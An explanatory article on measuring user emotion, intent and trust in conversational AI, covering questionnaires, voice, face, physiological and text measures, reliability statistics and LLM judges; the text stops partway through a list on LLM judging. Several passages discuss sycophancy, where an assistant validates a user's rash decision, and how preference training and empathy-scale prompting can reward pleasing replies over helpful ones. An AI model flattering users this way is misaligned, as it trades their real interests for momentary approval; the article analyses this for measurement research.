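# Measuring affect, user intent and trust in conversational AI

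## What affect, intent and trust mean, and what a good measure needs

Conversational AI is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language. The best-known examples are assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers mostly score assistants on accuracy (whether the answer matches the correct one), task success (for example, whether the code runs) and user ratings (a thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies).

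People also turn to assistants when they are upset or partway through a decision. In these conversations, it also matters whether the reply suited how the person felt, whether it answered what they meant, and whether they had good reason to trust it. None of these qualities has a natural unit. Researchers call qualities like these constructs, meaning qualities that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from indicators.

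Suppose a user writes to an assistant late at night, "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right." Most of the difficulties in measuring affect, intent and trust appear in that message.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Affect covers a person's feelings, both brief emotions and longer moods. Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or calm the person is). The message in the example could come from a user who is furious (unpleasant, high arousal) or worn out (unpleasant, low arousal).

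Felt emotion is what the user feels. Expressed emotion is what the message conveys, and it can differ from felt emotion because people edit themselves. Perceived emotion is what a reader, whether a friend, a paid annotator or a language model, infers from the message. For example, a frightened user can write something defiant that a reader takes for confidence.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured all three on social media posts. They collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, and each writer labelled the emotion the original event had caused and the emotion the post expressed. The main felt and expressed emotions differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% for joy to 15% for disgust. Three readers per post then tried to infer the writer's labels for 1,440 of the posts. On F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, individual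 readers reached 0.47 against the writers but 0.57 against one another. For joy the figures were 0.58 and 0.82. Readers often shared an interpretation that the writer did not hold, so an evaluation should not treat agreement among annotators as proof that they are right.

A US study found similar results. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own labels on 729 posts with labels from outside annotators and five language models. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models generally matched the writers' labels better than the human annotators did. These were 2024-era models, and newer ones may do better, but no reader can recover what a writer left out. When Bagdon and colleagues gave a classifier the writer's description of the event instead of the post, its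 F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

The alternative is to ask the person, but the answer depends on when one asks. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares speakers' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings in two sets of recorded speech, using a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence in the set where speakers rated themselves straight after talking, and 0.56 and 0.78 in the set where they watched the recording first. The second set used acted conversations, so timing may not explain the whole gap, but people who watch a recording of themselves are partly in an observer's position when they rate it.

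### What the user asks for, means and would want

Intent clarity is how clearly the available evidence points to one reading of what the user wants. It is low for this message. The user literally asks the assistant to say "you're right", but may want something else. "Quitting" probably refers to a job, but it could refer to a degree course or cigarettes. "Tell me I'm right" could be a request for encouragement from someone who decided weeks ago, or an invitation to object from someone who hasn't decided. One question from the assistant would make the intent clearer.

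There is also what the user would want on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for the degree to which people, judging from their later preferences, still support how things turned out. This depends on when it is measured, since the user may regret the resignation the next morning but be glad of it a year later.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, sets out a longer list of what an AI system could align with, and raises objections to its entries:

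- **Instructions.** A system that follows them literally can deliver what someone said and miss what they wanted.
- **Expressed intentions.** These come closer, but people form intentions on bad information.
- **Revealed preferences**, meaning those that behaviour shows. People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less.
- **Informed preferences**, meaning what the person would want if rational and informed. Nobody observes these. An evaluator has to apply a correction to the preferences people actually show.
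- **Interest or well-being**, meaning what is objectively best for the person. Philosophers disagree about what that consists of.

The later entries are the most worth measuring, but chat records provide the least evidence for them. A thumbs-up is evidence of little more than a revealed preference, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Anthropic's stated aim for its model Claude goes further. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, rejects "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness and asks for care for people's deeper interests and intentions. It also says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims conflict whenever an evaluator claims to know better than the user what the user really wants.

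### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude that the system will help them when they are uncertain or vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) traces this distinction to the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trustworthiness as properties of the system, such as competence and reliability.

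Suppose the assistant replies "You're right" and the user resigns the next morning. The resignation is weak evidence of reliance, because the user may have written the resignation letter the previous week. It is even weaker evidence of trust, since people also seek agreement from sources whose judgement they don't respect. An assistant with no information about the user's savings, contract or employer is not a trustworthy guide to this decision, even if it answers tax questions well.

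Trust and reliance do not always match in practice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions and found students who trusted AI little but relied on it heavily, while trusting human experts highly but relying on them little. The interviews suggest this was because the AI was easy to reach and anonymous, but they don't show how common the pattern is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* also cites experimental evidence that task complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on AI systems without changing how much they trust them.

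More trust is therefore a poor goal. Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is for the task at hand, and people can get this wrong by over-relying on a weak system or ignoring a good one. Reani and Tian (2026), in *LCAM*, add that gaining trust through warmth or fluency that its performance doesn't justify may make a system less aligned. To check calibration, an evaluator needs the user's attitude, the user's behaviour and the system's actual performance. Chat records supply little of this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they document what users say next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. In the example, the record stops around midnight, so it would not show whether the user later resigned.

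### Three definitions of emotional alignment

Emotional alignment, in its broadest sense, is how well an assistant's reply fits the user's emotional state and needs. Researchers have turned that into at least three different things to measure.

One is mirroring. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, describe emotional alignment as a tendency to mirror the other speaker by matching the valence they convey. They had a small humanoid robot talk to 42 students about sleep and caffeine, using either neutral lines or lines adapted to the emotions the students expressed. Students credited the adapted robot with more empathy and more of a mental life, but it was no more persuasive, and the students' own way of talking did not change. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) measures mirroring in conversations with companion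 chatbots. It scores each message for eight emotions and takes the cosine similarity between the user's scores and the chatbot's, which reaches 1 when the two have the same proportions. This takes little computation, but *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) argues that mirroring is a fragile basis for a long conversation, because each mirrored reply affects the next turn and small misreadings build up.

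Relief is the most common goal of emotional dialogue systems. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) coded a sample of 91 papers on emotional dialogue from their titles and abstracts. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed at relief. A standard benchmark scores relief by how much emotional intensity falls from the start of a conversation to the end. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) likewise tracks changes in valence and arousal after guided chats with a companion, and reports the largest gains in valence when users arrived anxious or dejected.

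The remaining definition concerns the person's longer-term interest. Wang and colleagues propose judging a system by whether it sustains four capacities in the user: regulating emotion, coping, making decisions the user endorses, and staying connected to other people. None of the 91 papers they reviewed measured these outcomes. Reani and Tian define the emotional side of alignment as a stance appropriate to the user's context and vulnerability. A system can fail at this by being cold or by overreaching, which includes simulated intimacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests).

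Here are two possible replies to the message about quitting. Reply A is "You're right. You've put up with this long enough. Go." Reply B is "It sounds as if tonight was the last straw. Before I agree, what would you live on next month?" The scores below are guesses, but they show how the definitions differ.

| Definition | What the evaluator scores | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Match between the emotion in the message and in the reply | High: same heat, same certainty | Low: calmer and more doubtful |
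| Relief | Change in the user's feelings after the reply | Probably high | Uncertain, and perhaps negative at first |
| Longer-term interest | The user's coping, decisions and relationships in later weeks | Poor if the user had no plan | Probably better, but nobody can tell that night |

The results in the table depend on the user's situation. If the user has a new job lined up and only needs courage, Reply A may come out best on every row. Relief also matters as a goal, and Wang and colleagues accept that acute or uncontrollable stress calls for validation and emotional support. The choice of measure has consequences when what the user wants to hear differs from what would help, because the definitions then conflict.

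### How a rating becomes a training target

The choice matters even more because developers use ratings to train assistants as well as to grade them. They show people two replies to the same message, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for alignment. If raters tend to prefer Reply A, training pushes the assistant towards Reply A for everyone, including the users without a plan.

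Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on preference data assumes that what people prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. Preference data capture comfort and validation immediately, but show much less about whether the same conversation helps a person manage their emotions in the long run. Their argument synthesizes other people's studies, and they do not blame training alone for the harms they list, but this difference follows directly from how developers collect the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes using preferences as evidence about people's values rather than as the target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target.

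### From a construct to a number

An operationalisation is the rule that turns a construct into something people can observe and count. To measure trust, an evaluator might ask users to rate it from 1 to 7, or might count how often they follow the assistant's advice. The count measures reliance, even if the evaluator reports it as trust.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators measure in stages. They should start with a broad idea, define it explicitly, build an instrument such as a questionnaire or classifier, and only then take measurements. Machine-learning researchers, they argue, often skip the definition. This causes problems with emotional alignment, where people can disagree about the definition (whether to score mirroring or relief) as well as the instrument (whether to score mirroring by cosine similarity or by human judgement). Better data can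 help with the choice of instrument, but it can't settle the definition.

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A new ten-item questionnaire on emotional fit, for example, has content validity if its items cover the important parts of the construct and nothing else. Ten questions about warmth would leave out whether the reply met the user's needs. The questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from established measures of the same or a similar construct. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't closely follow measures of different constructs. If emotional-fit scores rise and fall with how often the assistant agreed with the user, the questionnaire is probably measuring agreement. It has criterion validity if its scores are related to an outside outcome that the construct should affect, such as whether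 users regret their decisions a month later. Wallach and colleagues' closest term to criterion validity is predictive validity.

They also insist that evaluators check validity again in each new context. A scale that works for office software may fail for a companion chatbot, and comparing scores across months requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire still measures the same thing. Replacing the questionnaire with a model that estimates a user's score from their messages creates a new instrument, which needs its own validation. Without proper validation, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) regard such estimates as only weak approximations tied to a particular context, in *Long-term Measurements*.

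### Error, reliability and attenuation

Classical test theory, the standard model of measurement error, is a one-line equation:

observed score = true score + error

The technical term "true score" means the average that would result from repeating the same measurement endlessly. The term is slightly misleading because this average may differ from the truth about the person. If readers consistently mistake fear for anger, that mistake becomes part of the true score.

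Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. In the model it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Averaging repeated measurements raises reliability. If one rating has reliability ρ, the mean of K ratings has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), so averaging four ratings that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.8. Researchers often estimate these reliabilities with an intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ between cases with how much they differ within each case.

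Reliability also depends on which cases the evaluator picks. If the conversations are all about equally good, their true scores vary little, so measured reliability falls even if the rater has not changed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which concerns language models that score replies against written criteria, gives an example in which a reliability statistic was 0.52, the same value an error-free scorer would have produced.

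Noise has a predictable effect on correlations. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance of two measures, but they widen the spread of each, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. So the correlation shrinks, or attenuates:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between emotional fit and later well-being is 0.5, the fit measure has a reliability of 0.5, and the well-being questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. Emotional fit would then appear to explain 10% of the variance in well-being instead of 25%. A development team could easily conclude that emotional fit hardly matters and stop measuring it.

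Human ratings can be far less reliable in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, used workers' ratings averaged by occupation as its human benchmark. Those averages had an estimated reliability of 0.093. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, even an error-free score for each occupation would correlate with them at only about √0.093, or 0.30. A low correlation with human ratings may therefore be due to unreliable ratings rather than a poor judge.

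Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one, but when the estimated reliabilities are close to zero, the result can be larger than 1 in size, which is impossible for a true correlation. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this correction to two scores for how hard training images are to classify, and got impossible values in 70 of 100 image classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test.

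The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, which often won't be true in conversational AI. When the same tired user fills in the trust and well-being questionnaires in one sitting, or the same language model scores both a reply's empathy and the user's mood, one source of error can shift both scores in the same direction. The observed correlation can then be higher than the true one.

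## Measuring feelings from questionnaires, voice, face, body and text

An evaluator can measure a user's feelings by asking the user or by recording the user's voice, face, body or words. Evaluators can check these measures against one another when their errors have different sources. Researchers and vendors tend to call all the results "emotion", but the methods measure different things and often give different results for the same person.

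### Asking the person

The Self-Assessment Manikin is a questionnaire with three rows of cartoon figures and almost no words. One row runs from a frown to a smile (valence), another from sleepy to wide awake (arousal), and the third shows how much in control the person feels. The user marks one point in each row, usually on a nine-point scale. This takes seconds, so it suits people in the middle of another task.

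The international short form of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) lists ten words, including "inspired", "alert", "upset" and "nervous". The user rates each word from 1 to 5, and the evaluator adds up the five positive and five negative ratings separately, giving two scores between 5 and 25. Someone can score high on both, as many people would the night before resigning from a job. Because all five positive words describe energetic states, a user who calms down after a panic may have a lower negative score but no higher positive score. An evaluator who wants to detect calm therefore needs other items.

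Chat studies often give the questionnaire before and after the conversation and subtract. Subtraction makes scores less reliable. If both scores have the same spread and the same reliability r, and correlate with each other at c, then:

reliability of the change = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If the scores before and after a conversation each have a reliability of r = 0.8 and their correlation is c = 0.6, the change between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes the stable differences between people, which both scores share, but keeps the errors from both. People also tend to start an emotional conversation when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better half an hour later anyway. To find out how much the assistant contributed, the evaluator needs a comparison group that did something else for that half hour.

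Repeated momentary sampling avoids some of these problems by prompting people on their phones to report how they feel several times a day for a week or more. The reports show each person's usual level and range of feeling and depend little on memory. The main weakness is missing answers. People ignore prompts when they are busy, asleep or too upset to answer, so the missing moments are not a random sample of the week.

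Self-report is the most direct evidence of felt emotion, and on one theory it should take priority over all other measures. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* explains that if the same emotion can come with many different facial expressions and bodily states, no outside signal can identify it reliably, so the person's own account is the best evidence available. The paper adds that this makes it more important to understand biases in those accounts.

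Ratings can also mean different things to different groups. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed 2,185 short videos to people who answered in English or Japanese. For many named emotions, including fear and sadness, the two groups' ratings of the same videos correlated above 0.9 after a correction for noise. The correlation was 0.74 for valence and about −0.07 for arousal. Only 61 people answered in Japanese, so the exact figures may not replicate. Even so, a company would need evidence that arousal ratings mean the same thing in both languages (measurement invariance) before comparing average arousal between its English and Japanese users.

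### Voice

Prosody is how someone speaks as opposed to which words they choose. It includes pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. Software measures these features many times a second, and a model trained on recordings that people have already rated turns them into estimates of valence and arousal. Researchers often compare the estimates with the ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient:

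concordance = 2 × correlation × SD₁ × SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the concordance coefficient is lower when a model's scores are consistently too high or too low. If the scores follow the ratings perfectly but are always one standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) too low, the correlation is 1 and the concordance is 0.67.

A loud, fast, high-pitched voice usually indicates high arousal, but the user may be either delighted or furious. They may also just be walking upstairs or talking over a fan. Comparing people with their own earlier recordings helps, because some people always speak loudly.

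The choice of ratings matters more than the formula. El-Tawil and colleagues found that speakers and observers can disagree almost completely about arousal, so a high score against observers' ratings is weak evidence of what speakers felt. The recordings may also be unrepresentative. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* reports that most research on vocal expression has used portrayed emotions, which leaves little data on spontaneous speech.

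Many voice assistants never had access to prosody. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes the conventional design as a chain that first turns speech into text, which loses the prosody. Speech-native models work on representations of the sound itself and can keep these cues, but their internal decisions are harder to inspect. They may misread the cues, so they still need testing against speakers' own reports. An evaluator who grades voice conversations from transcripts alone also misses prosody.

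### Face

The Facial Action Coding System breaks any facial expression into visible muscle movements called action units. For example, action unit 1 is raising the inner part of the eyebrow, and action unit 2 is raising the outer part. Trained people or software that analyses video can do the coding.

The score can be used only as a description of movement. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* uses automated coding this way, as a measure of outward appearance that may not match what the person feels. Many products go further and translate combinations of movements into emotions, such as a scowl into anger. Psychologists have argued about that translation for decades.

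In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence on how often people show the expected facial expression when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and how rarely they show it when they don't. They call the first measure "reliability", which here doesn't mean repeatability. They drew on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, ranging from 15% to 25% across the emotions. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32.

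There was much less evidence on how often the expected face appears without the emotion, because most studies don't report it. That rate is needed to infer a feeling from a face. For example, if 100 of 1,000 users are angry, and angry users scowl 19% of the time while everyone else scowls 5% of the time, then 19 angry users and 45 others scowl. A scowling user therefore has about a 30% chance (19/64) of being angry. If the others scowl only 2% of the time, that chance rises to about 51%.

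People also use their faces to communicate with whoever is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled in the way that many researchers regard as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. A user alone at a laptop has no audience, so a blank face is weak evidence of how they feel.

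The review concludes that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than by chance, but not consistently or exclusively enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

Defenders of facial measurement have replied in two ways, one of which concerns how to interpret the size of the effect. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of emotion and expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger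 than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in the field. It also argues that some decisions about which studies to exclude made the effects look smaller.

Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding about people in general, but it leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, which is far too much for a system that has to decide how one particular user feels.

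The other reply is that researchers tested too few emotions. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal as Barrett's review, argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions, so a test of six stock expressions can't settle what faces reveal. Cowen and colleagues ran a larger test, using 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to the videos. From the expressions, they predicted how each video made viewers feel on average, across 21 dimensions of emotion. Predictions from a single person's recording correlated with the average feeling at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When they averaged the expressions of everyone who watched a video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80 after correction for sampling error.

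This is the best case for measuring expressions, but it supports a narrower use than most products offer. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the relevant variance in expression. By the formula for averaging ratings, ten people's reactions would capture about 63%. The corresponding figures for Japan are 3.1% and 24%. Averaging expressions across hundreds of consenting users could therefore help a developer compare two versions of an assistant, but it does little to justify a decision about one user.

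The conditions were also favourable. After people in pilot tests said they had been suppressing their reactions, the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers work at Google or at Hume AI, which develops emotion-measuring technology. The predictions concerned what viewers in general felt, not what the person in the recording felt.

Facial expressions differ between groups, which adds another source of error. Cowen and colleagues found that expressions of joy and disgust were much weaker in Japan than in North America and Europe, and their models transferred between countries much better once they had adjusted for intensity. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, reports that people from East Asian groups tended to tone down their expressions. *Mismatching Expressions* reports that autistic and non-autistic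 people also move their faces differently when expressing anger, happiness and sadness. Software trained on one group can misclassify people from another as calm or indifferent.

Newer software still misclassifies many spontaneous facial expressions. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* gives typical classification rates of 50% to 70% for automated analysis and 15% to 65% for human observers. European law also restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

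### Body

Skin conductance measures sweat gland activity. Two electrodes on the fingers pass a tiny current, which the skin conducts better when the glands are active. Evaluators score the slowly changing level of conductance and the brief rises that come a few seconds after an event.

Heart-rate variability measures how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. A common score, the root mean square of successive differences, is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals. For intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, and the score is about 44 milliseconds. The score often falls under stress, but breathing, exercise, age and posture affect it too.

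Bodily signals are hard to fake and can be recorded throughout a conversation without interrupting it. They mostly track arousal and effort, and give little information about valence. Barrett and colleagues observe that changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, do not reliably or specifically distinguish one emotion category from another. This is also why studies of faces usually rely on self-report or observers' judgements to decide which emotion was present.

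*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* shows how much these measures disagree in people using tutoring software. After the researchers grouped similar emotions together, self-report and automated facial analysis agreed in 75.6% of cases, with rates of 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. Skin conductance agreed with facial analysis 60% of the time and with self-report 41% of the time. These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement is due to chance. A wristband reading can suggest that something happened at a particular time, but the evaluator will have to ask the user what it was.

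### Text

The oldest way to score emotion in text is to count words. A researcher compiles lists of positive and negative words, and a program calculates:

score = (positive words − negative words) / total words

A word list would score the seven-word message "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right." as 1/7, or slightly cheerful, if its positive words include "right" and its negative words don't include "quitting". Word lists always give the same message the same score, and they need so little computation that they can be run on millions of messages. But they miss negation, sarcasm and anything a person conveys without an emotion word, and this message contains no emotion words.

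Trained classifiers take more of the sentence into account. They learn from labelled examples, and a well-known source is GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. A classifier trained on it gives each emotion a probability, and the evaluator sets a cut-off above which the emotion counts as present. The classifier learns how annotators read Reddit comments. Private messages to an assistant differ in tone and purpose, so an evaluator should check the classifier on those messages before trusting it.

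The annotators' own disagreement limits what any such classifier can achieve. A standard statistic is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators each mark 10% of messages as angry, they would agree on 82% of messages by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. Raw agreement is misleadingly high for rare emotions because most of it is agreement that the emotion is absent.

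Low agreement can come from careless annotation, in which case better instructions or more annotators will help. It can also arise because the message supports two readings, or because one annotator hears rudeness where another hears ordinary bluntness. Adding annotators will measure these disagreements more precisely but will not resolve them. If three of five annotators choose anger and two choose sadness, a majority vote records only "anger" and hides the disagreement. Recording the split as 60% anger and 40% sadness shows that an assistant may need to ask the user.

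In these cases there may be no correct label to recover. For perceived emotion, the spread of readers' answers is the result. The writer is the authority on felt emotion, but annotators label the text without consulting the writer. A classifier that matched its annotators perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes about writers' feelings. Such mistakes were common among the readers that Bagdon and colleagues tested.

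### Perceived empathy

The methods described so far try to measure the user's feelings. On perceived-empathy scales, users instead rate whether the assistant seemed to understand them and whether it responded well. These ratings don't measure whether the assistant feels anything.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed dataset of this type. Over about four weeks, employees of a large technology company brought their own problems to one of four chatbots whenever they wanted help. The analysis covers 695 conversations from the 109 people who completed at least five conversations and the final survey. About 30% of the conversations were about personal issues, and the rest were about work problems or practical tasks such as writing. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, but the method still works for new models.

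Participants filled in the short PANAS before each chat. Afterwards they rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, then rated the whole conversation on the same seven. The dimensions were understanding the user's feelings, understanding their point of view, responding appropriately, showing concern, showing interest, taking account of circumstances, and remembering earlier details. Participants could mark empathy as irrelevant, and they marked it as applicable in only 46% of turns.

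The seven ratings of whole conversations were closely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of items is, was 0.94. For standardised items, alpha follows the same formula as the reliability of averaged ratings, so this value implies an average correlation between items of about 0.69. This consistency doesn't show that the scale measures empathy. Scores also correlated at 0.62 with whether users thought the task had succeeded and at 0.66 with whether they found the interaction positive. Users who are pleased with the answer may simply rate every item highly. The scale would then have poor discriminant validity, because it wouldn't separate empathy from general satisfaction, and those uniform ratings can also produce a high alpha.

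Ratings of individual replies contain more information. In 8.4% of turns where all seven dimensions applied, users gave conflicting ratings, such as "poor" for one dimension and "good" for another. One participant wrote about a bad boss and rated a reply "very poor" because it was "jumping to solutions right away". Another described guilt over suing a sister and received a standard message saying the assistant couldn't help but a professional could. The participant accepted the advice but objected to the opening, calling the exchange a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

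In *SENSE-7*, users rated conversations with at least one poor reply about 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the user, the model and the topic. The order of the questions may have inflated this difference, because users rated each reply first and had any poor ones fresh in mind when they rated the whole conversation. They also completed the mood questionnaire after rating the replies, which could involve about 80 ratings for a typical ten-turn chat, so their answers reflect the rating task as well as the conversation.

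The GPT-4 chatbot with a special empathy prompt scored highest, by 0.35 to 0.47 points. Its prompt included questions based on the same seven dimensions as the scale, so the result shows that a developer can raise the score by describing the scale to the model. Suh and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to predict users' empathy ratings from 672 of the conversations. It chose the right level 49% of the time, while always guessing the most common level would have been right 47% of the time.

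Comparisons between chatbots and people give mixed results. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites findings that people rate language models' replies as more empathic than human ones, and suggests that the models have learned a template that readers like. *The Illusion of Empathy*, by Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, analysed 155 conversations and found that chatbots scored higher than human partners on conversation quality but lower on empathy. Reading a single reply differs from talking to someone, which may explain part of the conflict. Liu's result is also evidence that users can separate empathy from quality. Users would rate a template highly at first but perhaps lower after repeated use, so developers should have the same users complete the scale again over time.

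### The flow of the conversation

Conversations also leave evidence in their rhythm and direction. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tested how much a program can learn from this without judging the text. They first turned every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. They then calculated distances between the embeddings, along with the timing of turns:

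- **Repetition** is the average similarity between all pairs of the assistant's replies. It rises when the assistant apologises three times in much the same words.
- **Trend in relevance** is the slope of the distance between each user message and its reply over the conversation. A rising line means the assistant is drifting away from what the user says.
- **Volatility** is the average distance from each turn to the next, which jumps when someone abruptly changes the subject.
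- **Gap time** is the median number of seconds between turns.

The researchers trained a model to predict users' satisfaction, on a five-point scale, from these and similar features in about 2,100 conversations. They then tested whether models could pick the conversation a user preferred from pairs that the same user had rated differently. Guessing would be right half the time. The model using flow features was right for 68.2% of pairs, a language model that read the full transcript for 70.0%, and the two combined for 80.2%. The separate models disagreed on 38.7% of pairs. Because each pair has only two possible answers, one model was right whenever they disagreed, which left room for the combined model to do much better than either.

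Users were less satisfied when conversations were longer or more repetitive. Satisfaction was lowest when a good first reply was followed by an erratic conversation, and highest when a poor start was followed by a stable one. It also fell sharply when the user kept to a consistent line of questions but the replies became less relevant. These patterns depended on the task. Drifting from the goal lowered satisfaction in troubleshooting but mattered much less in brainstorming.

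Other results are harder to interpret. Gooding and Grefenstette write that more topical cohesion means higher satisfaction, but the coefficient in their results is negative. Several features measure distance from a goal that participants had written down for the study, which ordinary users don't do. Gooding and Grefenstette also describe the method as inherently privacy-preserving, but a system has to process the text to produce the embeddings, so users' privacy still depends on what the operator keeps.

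The larger limitation is that the model learned to predict satisfaction, which is different from the user's mood or benefit. If a user says "Tell me I'm right" and the assistant promptly replies "You're right", the conversation is short, relevant and smooth, so the model may predict high satisfaction even if the answer didn't help the user.

### When the measures disagree about one user

Suppose the user from that example talks to a voice assistant for ten minutes instead of typing, then gets a short questionnaire. The scores below are invented, but disagreement like this is common.

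| Source | Result | What it is evidence of | A decision it could justify | A decision it could not justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the chat | Valence 7 out of 9, arousal 3 out of 9 | How the user says they feel now | Counting this user as calm in a comparison of two versions of the assistant | Concluding that the user was calm when the chat began |
| Voice during the opening message | Arousal two standard deviations above this user's average | Activation while speaking | Speaking more slowly, or asking whether tonight is a good time to decide | Recording that the user was angry |
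| Classifier on the transcript | Neutral, with a probability of 0.7 | Emotion that readers would find in the words | Counting how often users express emotion openly | Skipping a check-in because the user seems fine |

All three results could be correct. The user may have been agitated at the start, used words that carried no obvious emotion, and felt better ten minutes later. The user might also have been out of breath, or have answered the questionnaire politely just to get rid of it. An average of the three scores would hide these possibilities and would not measure what the user felt at any one time.

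The evaluator should require more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. If the voice reading is wrong, a gentle question about timing takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Contacting a relative or refusing to discuss the resignation could do real harm, and none of these scores is nearly strong enough to justify either. The assistant can also ask the user before it agrees with anything: "You sound tense. Is that about the job, or just a long day?"

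## Language models as raters of a user's state

A language model can answer almost any question about a whole conversation, including some that a word list can't, such as whether the user has come to depend on the assistant for comfort. Researchers call a model that scores conversations against written criteria an LLM judge. It needs instructions but no labelled examples, so a company can score millions of conversations without anyone reading them. Like a human reader, an LLM judge measures perceived emotion.

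### From a transcript to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often users turn to an assistant for emotional support. An LLM judge produces that figure in five steps:

1. The evaluator chooses what to score (one message, a message and its reply, or a whole conversation) and whether the question concerns the user or the assistant.
2. The evaluator writes the question, often with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
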